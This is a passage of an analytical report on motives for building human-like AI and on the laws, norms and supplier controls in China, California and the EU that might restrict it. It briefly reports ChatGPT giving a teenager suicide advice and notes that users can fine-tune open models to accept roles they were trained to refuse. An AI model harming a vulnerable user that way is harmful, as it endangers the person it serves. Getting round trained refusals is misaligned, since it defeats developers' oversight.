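Unlike a mourner who rebuilds a dead friend, a group with a cause needs an audience, though not paying customers. Campaigners have long used photographs and personal testimony to make people care about strangers they will never meet, and a machine that people respond to as a person could do the same. It could speak for someone who is dead or absent, ask for donations, or argue that AI systems deserve rights. A group worried about human-like AI could even build one as a warning, though Suleyman gave his warning in an essay.

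### Phone calls in the voices of the dead

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him and 16 other people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018. On the sixth anniversary, his parents' group, Change the Ref, launched a website called the Shotline with March For Our Lives, a group founded by students from the school. It let visitors send members of Congress a phone call in the recreated voice of someone who had died by gunfire. *The voices of kids murdered in the Parkland mass shooting* (Spencer, 2024) reports that the families gave an AI company recordings of their relatives and suggested changes to the tone. Northeastern University identifies the company as ElevenLabs.

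The site opened with six voices, including that of a ten-year-old boy who died in the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. March For Our Lives' *Voices lost to gun violence return to call lawmakers with their stories* gives the text of the messages. In Joaquin's message, the voice says that his parents used AI to recreate it and asks, "How many dead voices will you hear before you finally listen?" The campaigners weren't trying to make anyone think the caller was alive.

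By September 2024 people had sent more than 160,000 calls, according to Texas Public Radio's *More than 160,000 calls made to Congress* (2024). This is evidence that supporters liked using the site, but not that any lawmaker changed a vote. Patricia Oliver said that nothing changes when people keep hearing the same lecturers cite the same statistics.

The Olivers had already made an AI video of Joaquin in 2020, in which he urged young people to vote for stricter gun laws. One viewer complained that they had "put words in a dead kid's mouth." Manuel Oliver answered that he knew exactly what his son thought, because Joaquin had written so much about it online.

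The Shotline's calls were recordings, so people who answered them could not ask questions. In August 2025 the Olivers let the journalist Jim Acosta interview an avatar of Joaquin on what would have been his 25th birthday. Semafor reports that they built it from things Joaquin had written, said and posted, and that it talked for five minutes about basketball, *Star Wars* and guns, with choppy speech and a stiff face. Mediaite's *Dad Hits Back At Critics Slamming Jim Acosta Talk With AI Model* describes a clip in which the avatar recommends music to Manuel Oliver at a birthday celebration and gets a laugh by reacting when he pauses mid-question.

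Many people hated the interview. TheWrap's *Jim Acosta’s Interview With AI Parkland Shooting Victim Torched* quotes one who called it a "grotesque puppet show". BOOM's *Interview Of An AI-Resurrected Shooting Victim* reports that Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at UC Berkeley, said the avatar couldn't reasonably represent what the boy would want to say. His point is hard to answer, since a teenager's posts from 2018 can't show what he would think at 25. The article also reports that others pointed out that survivors of the shooting are alive and can speak for themselves.

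The Olivers are still the best evidence that a cause can motivate people to build such machines. They made three versions of their son in five years despite the criticism, and the last could hold a conversation. Manuel Oliver told Acosta he wanted the avatar to have its own social media presence and debate on stage, which would require a more lasting character. His motives were mixed, though. He said he wasn't trying to bring Joaquin back, but he enjoyed hearing his voice again.

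### A victim's statement in court

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, spent two years listing things she wanted to say at the sentencing. NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot* recounts that she got stuck when she sat down to write, but could clearly imagine what her brother would say. So in 2025 she played the court a video of an AI version of him.

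The avatar first explained that it was a recreation based on Pelkey's picture and voice. It told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness and that in another life the two could probably have been friends. "Our goal was to make the judge cry," Wales said, according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025).

Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that he found it genuine and thought Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character others had described. He then sentenced the defendant to ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecutors wanted. Friends and relatives had also spoken, so it is hard to tell how much the video affected the sentence.

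The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction on 30 September 2026 but ordered a new sentencing. It ruled that the video wasn't reliable, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the figure telling the court that it was "a true representation" of Pelkey. The state and the victim's family had argued that the video was clearly his sister's work and no different from other videos that families show at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

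The trial judge knew that the figure was artificial, because it said so in the video, but he still credited Pelkey with forgiveness that Wales had put there. Schwitzgebel's imaginary shoppers react in much the same way to an obvious robot. A campaigner therefore doesn't have to deceive anyone to benefit from a human-like machine. Wales also had a private reason for making the video. KVIA reports that she called the recreation "healing" for her family.

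### Invented people, an artificial Jesus and AI rights

Campaigners can also invent people. AAP's *The AI avatars rallying Australians to their cause* describes a social media user who generated a range of female avatars to promote anti-immigration protests. The sociologist Jessamy Perriam suggests that such faces make a message more acceptable while keeping its author anonymous, and doubts that as many people would respond to the real author talking into a webcam. Unlike the Olivers, this user wanted presentable strangers and could easily swap one for another.

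Religious groups already have a figure to model an AI on. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an AI Jesus in its confessional for about two months, as an art project with a local university. Visitors asked questions, and a face on a screen answered them. The chapel treated the installation as an experiment, which suggests curiosity more than a wish for a permanent artificial Jesus.

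A group that wants recognition for AI seems to have the most direct reason to build a machine that appears to have feelings. The United Foundation of AI Rights, a small group, counts a chatbot called Maya as a co-founder, alongside the Texas businessman Michael Samadi. It says somebody should look out for any AI systems that are conscious, but doesn't claim that all of them are. Its chatbots developed through conversations on ChatGPT, so its members contributed characters rather than new technology.

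Advocacy, research and religious groups that might build human-like AI have little support so far. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) observes that no political party or ethics committee advocates for conscious AI. Building a machine that pleads for rights might not win more support, since sceptics could reply that its makers designed it to plead.

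### A fundraiser that outperformed professionals

Charities have a more ordinary motive, which is to raise money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could raise more than professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes for the best. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

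The experiment's 2,888 participants each typed messages to the AI or a canvasser, or chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted ten minutes. Afterwards, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

| Conversation partner | Participants | Extra donation compared with the neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3p |
| Professional canvasser | 1,019 | 6.6p |

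The AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers'. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. However, participants were giving from a pound they had only just received, which is easier to part with than their own savings. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new £1 bonus and detected no remaining effect from either kind of conversation.

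### Whether seeming human helped

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so some donors may have believed a human was asking. It's therefore unclear whether the AI did well because it seemed like a person or because of what it wrote.

The best evidence comes from another of their experiments, in which AI systems and champion debaters tried to change people's minds about British policies. Normally the AI replied in under a second with nearly 300 words. In one version, the researchers made it take a minute and a half to write about 55 words, as the debaters did. Participants rated this slower AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but it shifted their opinions 4.2 points less and did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

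The slower AI gave less information, making about 12 checkable claims per conversation compared with the normal AI's 37. Across all the groups of humans and machines, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. But the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false, so these results don't show that good arguments won.

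The donation experiment had no slowed-down AI, so the same explanation may not apply to giving. In earlier research by some of the same researchers, conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Donors rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, but they rated it higher on everything they were asked about, perhaps just because it had convinced them. A better test would use the same AI with every donor and randomly give it a name, a life story and a personality in half the conversations.

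For now, a charity has good reason to build a fluent AI fundraiser but little evidence that it should make it human-like. The case for a human-like fundraiser might be stronger if the charity wanted donors to keep giving. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when the sender and recipient already know each other. If that were also true of an AI that a donor had known for months, a charity would benefit from giving its fundraiser a stable character and a good memory. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody talked to the fundraiser for more than one session.

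### Performances and conversations

Olteanu and colleagues distinguish people who interact with a simulation from spectators, who only watch or listen to it. Most people who encountered the advocacy and court recreations were spectators.

| System | Could people talk with it? | Time in use |
|---|---|---|
| Shotline calls | No | At least seven months |
| Pelkey video | No | One sentencing |
| Oliver avatar | Yes | An interview and a birthday event, with more planned |
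| AI Jesus in Lucerne | Yes | About two months |
| AI fundraiser | Yes | About ten minutes per donor |

None of these kept one character going with the same people for years. The Shotline lasted longest, but it only repeated a script. A campaign or a court hearing needs little more than that, because the audience hears the message once and the speaker doesn't need to remember them.

Campaigners also have reason to prefer a script because they can control what it says. In the recorded call, Joaquin's voice accuses lawmakers of never having cared. When Acosta asked the avatar about guns, it recommended "a mix of stronger gun control laws, mental health support, and community engagement." That answer was generic, whereas the Olivers want to ban the sale of weapons like the one that killed their son. An avatar that can talk more freely may sound more like an ordinary chatbot and less like the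 person or cause it is supposed to represent.

These cases are strong evidence that some people want artificial persons for reasons other than profit, but much weaker evidence that they want the kind Suleyman describes. They also show that groups can obtain skills that a lone hobbyist lacks. The Shotline, for example, had an advertising agency, MullenLowe, and a voice company. If a group like this decided it needed a lasting character, it could probably get one made.

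### Simulated people for social science

Researchers imitate people to study them. Besides the simulation of 1,052 individuals, Olteanu and colleagues list models of particular Supreme Court justices that predict their rulings, and simulated volunteers for pilot studies and opinion polls. Other researchers simulate communities, or a government's response to a disaster, which they could hardly stage with real people.

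A simulated voter only has to answer a questionnaire the way a real one would. Nobody needs to form a relationship with it, so it doesn't need a face, a voice or any memory of the last survey. Most of these systems imitate people without being human-like in this report's sense, although a detailed model of one person's attitudes would be a useful starting point for a simulation of that person that someone could talk to.

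Some objections to these simulations are practical. Models tend to reproduce dominant opinions instead of those of the people they stand in for, and to treat a social group as if all its members thought alike. Better models might overcome this, but they wouldn't answer the other complaint that Olteanu and colleagues report, that replacing participants with software takes away one of the ways marginalised people can influence decisions about them.

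### Building conscious AI on purpose

Fernandez and colleagues found several groups in universities and industry that are openly trying to build a machine that really is conscious. They identify three motives: a conscious system might solve problems better, a machine that could feel might understand human values and so be safer, and building one might help explain what consciousness is. VanRullen, a researcher in the field, wants public money for such work because conscious AI developed in a private laboratory might escape public scrutiny.

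This is better evidence of motive than a campaign video, since these groups have skilled staff and an explicit goal. A conscious machine needn't be human-like, but a system with a model of itself, or with states that feel good or bad, would probably also come closer to matching Suleyman's list. Work on conscious machines therefore overlaps with work on human-like ones where researchers try to give a system those features.

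Fernandez and colleagues argue that nobody should intentionally build conscious AI, at least until people understand the risks and benefits much better. Because there is no reliable test for consciousness in machines, they argue, society could make either of two mistakes. It could treat conscious systems as mere tools and cause vast suffering, possibly more than humans inflict on animals. Or it could mistake unconscious systems for conscious ones and protect them at the expense of people and animals. They consider the first mistake worse.

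They also warn of humans losing power to AI, of international conflict and of people becoming depraved. The decision to build conscious machines would be hard to reverse, because getting rid of them would mean some form of violence. They find the promised benefits speculative, because a conscious machine might be no more capable or safe than an unconscious one, and what researchers learned from it might not apply to other minds.

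Fernandez and colleagues follow the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in proposing a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that explicitly aims at conscious AI. The moratorium could be revised if knowledge improved, and governments could begin by refusing to fund such projects. Fernandez and colleagues don't expect a ban to start a race to break it, because the benefits of conscious AI are so unclear.

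The argument is persuasive for a laboratory that depends on grants and must justify its work by the results, but less so for someone like Downes, who needs no grant or clear benefit and would build a seemingly conscious machine just to ask it what it feels like. The moratorium would also do little about the second mistake. A companion that nobody intended to be conscious could still convince its users that it was, and Fernandez and colleagues themselves mention that some Replika users have come to believe their companions are sentient.

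### Creating minds for ethical reasons

People might also build digital minds for ethical reasons. Some of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey suggested that people might create large populations of happy digital beings because they accept totalist utilitarianism, the view that every additional happy life makes the world better. Participants also suggested that people might develop advanced "post-humans" to succeed humanity. They mentioned digital children too, and the wish to create a digital mind for its own sake.

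This is weak evidence that anyone will do so. Caviola and Saad list a consideration if even one participant raised it, and these participants were predicting what other people might want. Some participants noted that ethical concern could equally discourage builders, because whoever creates a mind may owe it something. A builder who hopes to add happiness would also have to be confident that digital minds would have good lives, and about a fifth of those who answered expected their lives to be bad on balance.

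Still, this motive is unusual because it has no natural limit. A mourner wants one particular companion, while someone who thinks each happy mind improves the world has a reason to make as many as they can afford. A single rich believer could create a very large number. Successors to humanity might well talk and behave like people, but a being made only to be happy might never meet a human.

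## Whether laws, norms and control of access can prevent it

Ma, Kuyda and Rohrer built their artificial characters before any law dealt specifically with them. In 2026, rules on AI that behaves like a person came into force in China, California and the European Union. Suleyman wants developers to adopt norms against AI that seems conscious, and the companies that own the leading models can refuse to supply artificial characters. The argument's fourth premise, that nothing stops every willing builder, fails only if these measures reach everyone who might build such a character.

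### China's rules on human-like services

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, the measures apply to anyone who uses AI to offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication. Tools for customer service, work assistance, teaching and research are not covered if they involve no such interaction.

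A provider must make clear to users that they are talking to AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them to watch how long they spend on it. If a user seems to be growing dependent, the provider must state in a pop-up, or something equally noticeable, that AI is producing the replies. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and may not aim to replace users' social lives. They must assess a service's safety before launching it and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. App stores must check these assessments.

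The measures don't ban human-like AI and even encourage providers to develop companionship services for the elderly. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for a company like ByteDance, although regulators can also order a provider to shut a service down. Doubao and Qwen nevertheless closed their features for user-made characters when the measures took effect. The measures don't forbid adults from creating characters, so the companies went further than required, perhaps because they didn't want to be held responsible for what users wrote.

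The measures don't apply to someone who runs a companion at home for private use, because that person offers no service to the public. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that internal use and research are probably outside too, and that the measures are unlikely to cover providers based abroad. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, complain that it is unclear whom the measures regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Separate duties could matter to a company whose model is used in somebody else's companion app, but would probably make little difference to a person who talks privately to a downloaded model.

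One article may even help people who build human-like AI at home, because it requires providers to let users copy their chat records. Such records were most of what Yezi needed to rebuild Jianwen.

### California's companion chatbot laws

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*.

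Under SB 243, an operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

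On 10 September 2026 the governor signed a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice on it. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces the duties towards minors with much stricter ones from July 2027. By default, a companion can't use its memory of earlier conversations with a child, and the child can talk to it for only an hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop it from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human", simulating romantic interest, or claiming to understand the child through a special relationship.

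These rules remove several of Suleyman's eight ingredients, but only for children. They could also affect some adults, because an operator that doesn't establish its users' ages has to apply the children's protections to everyone.

The state has generally preferred to regulate how companions behave. In 2025 the governor vetoed a bill that would have kept minors away from any companion that might foreseeably do certain kinds of harm (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). Business groups opposed an earlier draft of SB 1119, and one of them thought it would cost startups disproportionately, according to the same analysis. OpenAI supported the law that passed (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). A large company can afford age checks and risk assessments more easily than a small one, so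 the law may reduce the number of companies that sell companions more than the number of people who use them.

Both laws define an operator as a "person", so an operator needn't be a company. A hobbyist who put a free companion on a public website could be an operator. A hobbyist who keeps it for private use probably isn't, because nobody else can use it. Lending it to a friend is a harder case, because SB 243 refers to making a "platform" available, but SB 1119 refers only to making a chatbot available to a user, which might include a friend. A prosecutor would be unlikely to hear about the loan.

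### The European duty to disclose

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists chatbots, avatars, humanoid robots and companion devices among the systems the duty covers. Providers of some generative systems already on sale had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output, but William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* explains that they got no extra time to tell people they are talking to a machine.

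The position of someone who builds a human-like system at home is less clear under the EU's AI Act than in China, because the Act can treat a person who builds a system for their own use as a provider. The Act's general exemption for open-source software doesn't cover systems under Article 50, and the European Commission (2026) discusses open-source releases in a separate part of its guidelines. But providers don't have to disclose that a system is AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. A woman who has installed a model, written its persona and named it knows that it is AI, so she would have no further duty under the Act.

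Disclosure also does little to make a machine less human-like. It stops people from being fooled, but Replika's users know they are talking to software, and the Arizona judge knew the figure in Pelkey's video was artificial. A company could comply fully with Article 50 and still sell a companion that adults treat as a person.

A legislature could go further and ban private possession, as many do with some kinds of images. To enforce the ban, police would have to search home computers for a program whose parts are mostly legal and have many ordinary uses.

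### Suleyman's design norms

Norms could in principle reach further than law, because people often obey them without the threat of punishment. Suleyman proposes that AI should always present itself as AI and never claim to feel shame, guilt, jealousy or a desire to compete. He also says it shouldn't claim to suffer or to want a life of its own, because such claims trigger human empathy. He wants companies to agree on a declaration of what AI systems are and are not, and to share methods for leading users away from believing that a system is conscious.

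He doesn't think a stock disclaimer is enough. He thinks developers should also build in discontinuities, so that users notice there is no single person behind the replies. For example, if a user asks an AI companion about its weekend, it could answer that nothing happens to it between conversations.

Reminders probably would not work, since many people become attached to machines they know to be machines. A reminder could also come at a bad moment, such as when a lonely user has just described a bereavement. Companies have a commercial reason to resist reminders too, because users who want the illusion can switch to a rival whose companion doesn't keep breaking it. That is a good reason to put the norm into law, as Suleyman suggests, because a law binds the rival as well. California has done this for children.

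A more philosophical objection is that some future system might really have feelings, and developers who had trained it to deny them would have hidden one of the few signs anyone could look for. Suleyman can answer that a system's claims to have feelings aren't evidence anyway, because a system that learned from human writing would talk about feelings whether or not it had any. He is right, but a trained denial isn't evidence either, for the same reason. Training a system to say that it has no reliable way of knowing would be more honest. SB 1119 seems to allow this, since it restricts claims of consciousness but doesn't require denials.

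If the persona account by Marks and colleagues is right, following the norm would also take continuing work. A company with a large research staff can do that work, but a hobbyist who does none of it will probably get a more human-like system than the norm allows.

Norms work on people who care what others think of their projects. Microsoft's customers, employees and investors can all object to a product, but if someone like Downes built the machine at home, they could keep it secret.

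### Metzinger's moratorium, and who supports a ban

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) that a conscious machine might suffer, and that people could copy it many times before they understood what they had made. He therefore wants a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it.

The words "knowingly risks" make his ban broader than the one Fernandez and colleagues propose, which covers only research that explicitly aims at consciousness. A laboratory could escape the narrower ban by describing its purpose differently. But the broader one could cover much ordinary AI development, because anyone who thinks large language models have even a small chance of being conscious could say that every company training one is knowingly taking the risk. Without a reliable test for consciousness, the scope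 of the broader ban would depend on which theory of consciousness the regulators adopted.

In a nationally representative US survey, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues found that 69% of adults in 2023 supported banning the development of sentient AI, and that opposition to building such systems had grown since 2021. But this was before many people had used an AI companion with a good memory. Supporting a ban in a survey also requires no sacrifice, so the result doesn't show what people would give up to have one.

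Experts are less united. Those Caviola and Saad surveyed slightly favoured a moratorium on digital minds until 2040, but they disagreed widely, and that preference may only reflect who answered.

Both surveys asked about machines that really have experiences. A person could support banning those and still see no harm in a companion that only seems to have them. Strong public support would make a law easier to pass and discourage companies from defying it. But it is little evidence that nobody will build human-like AI, because the 31% of American adults who didn't support the ban are roughly 80 million people, and only one of them would have to build it.

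### What a model's owner can control

The companies that own models have more direct control than governments do over the characters their models play. During training, a company decides which character its model plays by default, and can reward it for declining certain roles, such as claiming to be a living human. When the model is in use, the company can add instructions that take priority over the customer's. Its terms of use can forbid some characters, and it can monitor conversations, close the accounts of customers who break the terms and, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

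OpenAI used several of these powers against Project December, and they worked in the sense that Samantha lost the model that made her convincing. A company can use such powers on anyone who uses its API, including people unknown to regulators.

Refusal is also imprecise. A novelist who wants dialogue for a dying character and a widower who wants the model to speak as his late wife may ask for much the same text. A company that refused every expression of suffering would ruin the model for fiction, games and the training of counsellors, so most companies will refuse less than Suleyman would like. Suppliers also compete, and a customer refused by one can try another. Refusal would stop API users completely only if every supplier with a good enough model, in every country, refused.

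A developer loses all of these powers once it releases a model's parameters. The developer and other sites that host the files can take them down, but they can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. A licence may forbid human-like characters, but the developer can't enforce it against people whose use of the model it can't see. Users can also fine-tune the model to accept roles that the developer trained it to refuse.

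A developer could try to leave an ability out of a model. This is feasible for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent, because a model can do most other things without it. It is much harder for human-likeness, because models learn language from text in which people talk, argue and grieve, and a model trained without such text would be a poor assistant.

Developers can still decide not to release the weights of their next models. Home-built companions would not improve much after that, because hobbyists would have to keep using the open-weight models of 2026 while companies moved on to newer ones. But people could still build human-like companions, since an open-weight model from 2024 could already pass for human.

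### One character under the same rules

Suppose three parties each make a character with the same voice, memory and manner. A company sells its character as a companion app with two million users. A campaign uses its character as an avatar of a dead teenager to talk to voters. A widower runs his on his own computer as a copy of his wife. For comparison, suppose all of the rules apply to each of them.

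| Measure | Companion app | Campaign's avatar | Widower's companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | Apply in full | Apply only if voters form a continuing emotional bond with it | Don't apply |
| California's laws | Apply in full | Apply only if it can sustain a relationship | Almost certainly don't apply |
| EU disclosure duty | Company must tell users | Developer must ensure that voters know, unless it is obvious | Asks nothing more of him |
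| Suleyman's norms | Bad publicity if the company ignores them | Conflict with the avatar's purpose | Nobody sees a breach |
| Supplier's terms of use | Supplier can cut the company off | Supplier can cut the campaign off | No supplier to cut him off |

The company has the most to lose. It has an address, bank accounts and a place in the app stores, and every measure in the table can affect it through at least one of these. It could still sell the companion to adults if it assessed the risks, told users what they were talking to and had a procedure for emergencies. The rules would change the product and make it more expensive to run, which might close a business as weak as Character.AI's.

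The laws only partly cover the campaign, because the Chinese and Californian definitions are both based on a lasting relationship, and the campaign's avatar talks to each voter for only a few minutes. Telling voters that the avatar is AI would do the campaign little harm, since the Shotline openly disclosed that its messages were AI. Suleyman's norm would do much more harm, because the avatar would lose most of its purpose if it couldn't say what it felt when it was shot. Lawmakers may still close the gap. By the end of April 2026, China's internet regulator had published separate draft rules on digital virtual humans, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

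The widower escapes all five measures, although his companion may be the most human-like of the three. He has no reason to make it break the illusion or to limit its memory, and it can tell him every evening that it loves him. If he rented a model through an API instead, he would be nearly as vulnerable as the campaign, and one company could suddenly end the project by changing its terms.

### Fewer machines, or none

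The example supports the claim that restrictions make human-like machines less common but don't prevent them from existing. Rules are easiest to enforce on large sellers, which have most of the users. But rules don't necessarily reduce the number of human-like machines that large sellers supply. China's measures give companies a recognised way to launch an AI companion, and the state wants more companions for old people. A worried family might also be more willing to buy one that has passed a safety assessment.

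Someone who thinks restrictions could do more might reply that they also shrink the pool of hobbyists, because without commercial apps fewer people would find out that they want a companion. People who hide a hobby because of stigma also don't exchange advice about it. Xue Hanlin could help strangers only because he could publish his export tool openly.

The reply is right that restrictions would shrink the pool of builders, but at least one builder remains likely unless the reduction is very large. If people decide independently, restrictions must cut the expected number of builders to about 0.7 to bring the chance of at least one below 50%. That means stopping 93% of them if ten were expected, and 99.93% if a thousand were. Past restraint was most complete where builders were few and easy to find, but people with home computers are numerous and hard to find.

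Something like this has already happened in China. The closures at Doubao and Qwen surely reduced the number of companions in use, but they also gave some people a reason to build their own and to stop relying on companies. Nobody has properly measured either effect.

The restrictions came too late to prevent the first human-like machine under the loosest definition of the term. Very few hobbyists may have the skill and patience to build one that meets the strictest definition, so stopping most of them could delay it considerably. Only an obstacle that stopped every builder at once would limit the chance that such a machine is ever built, and no law, norm or supplier's policy now in force does that.
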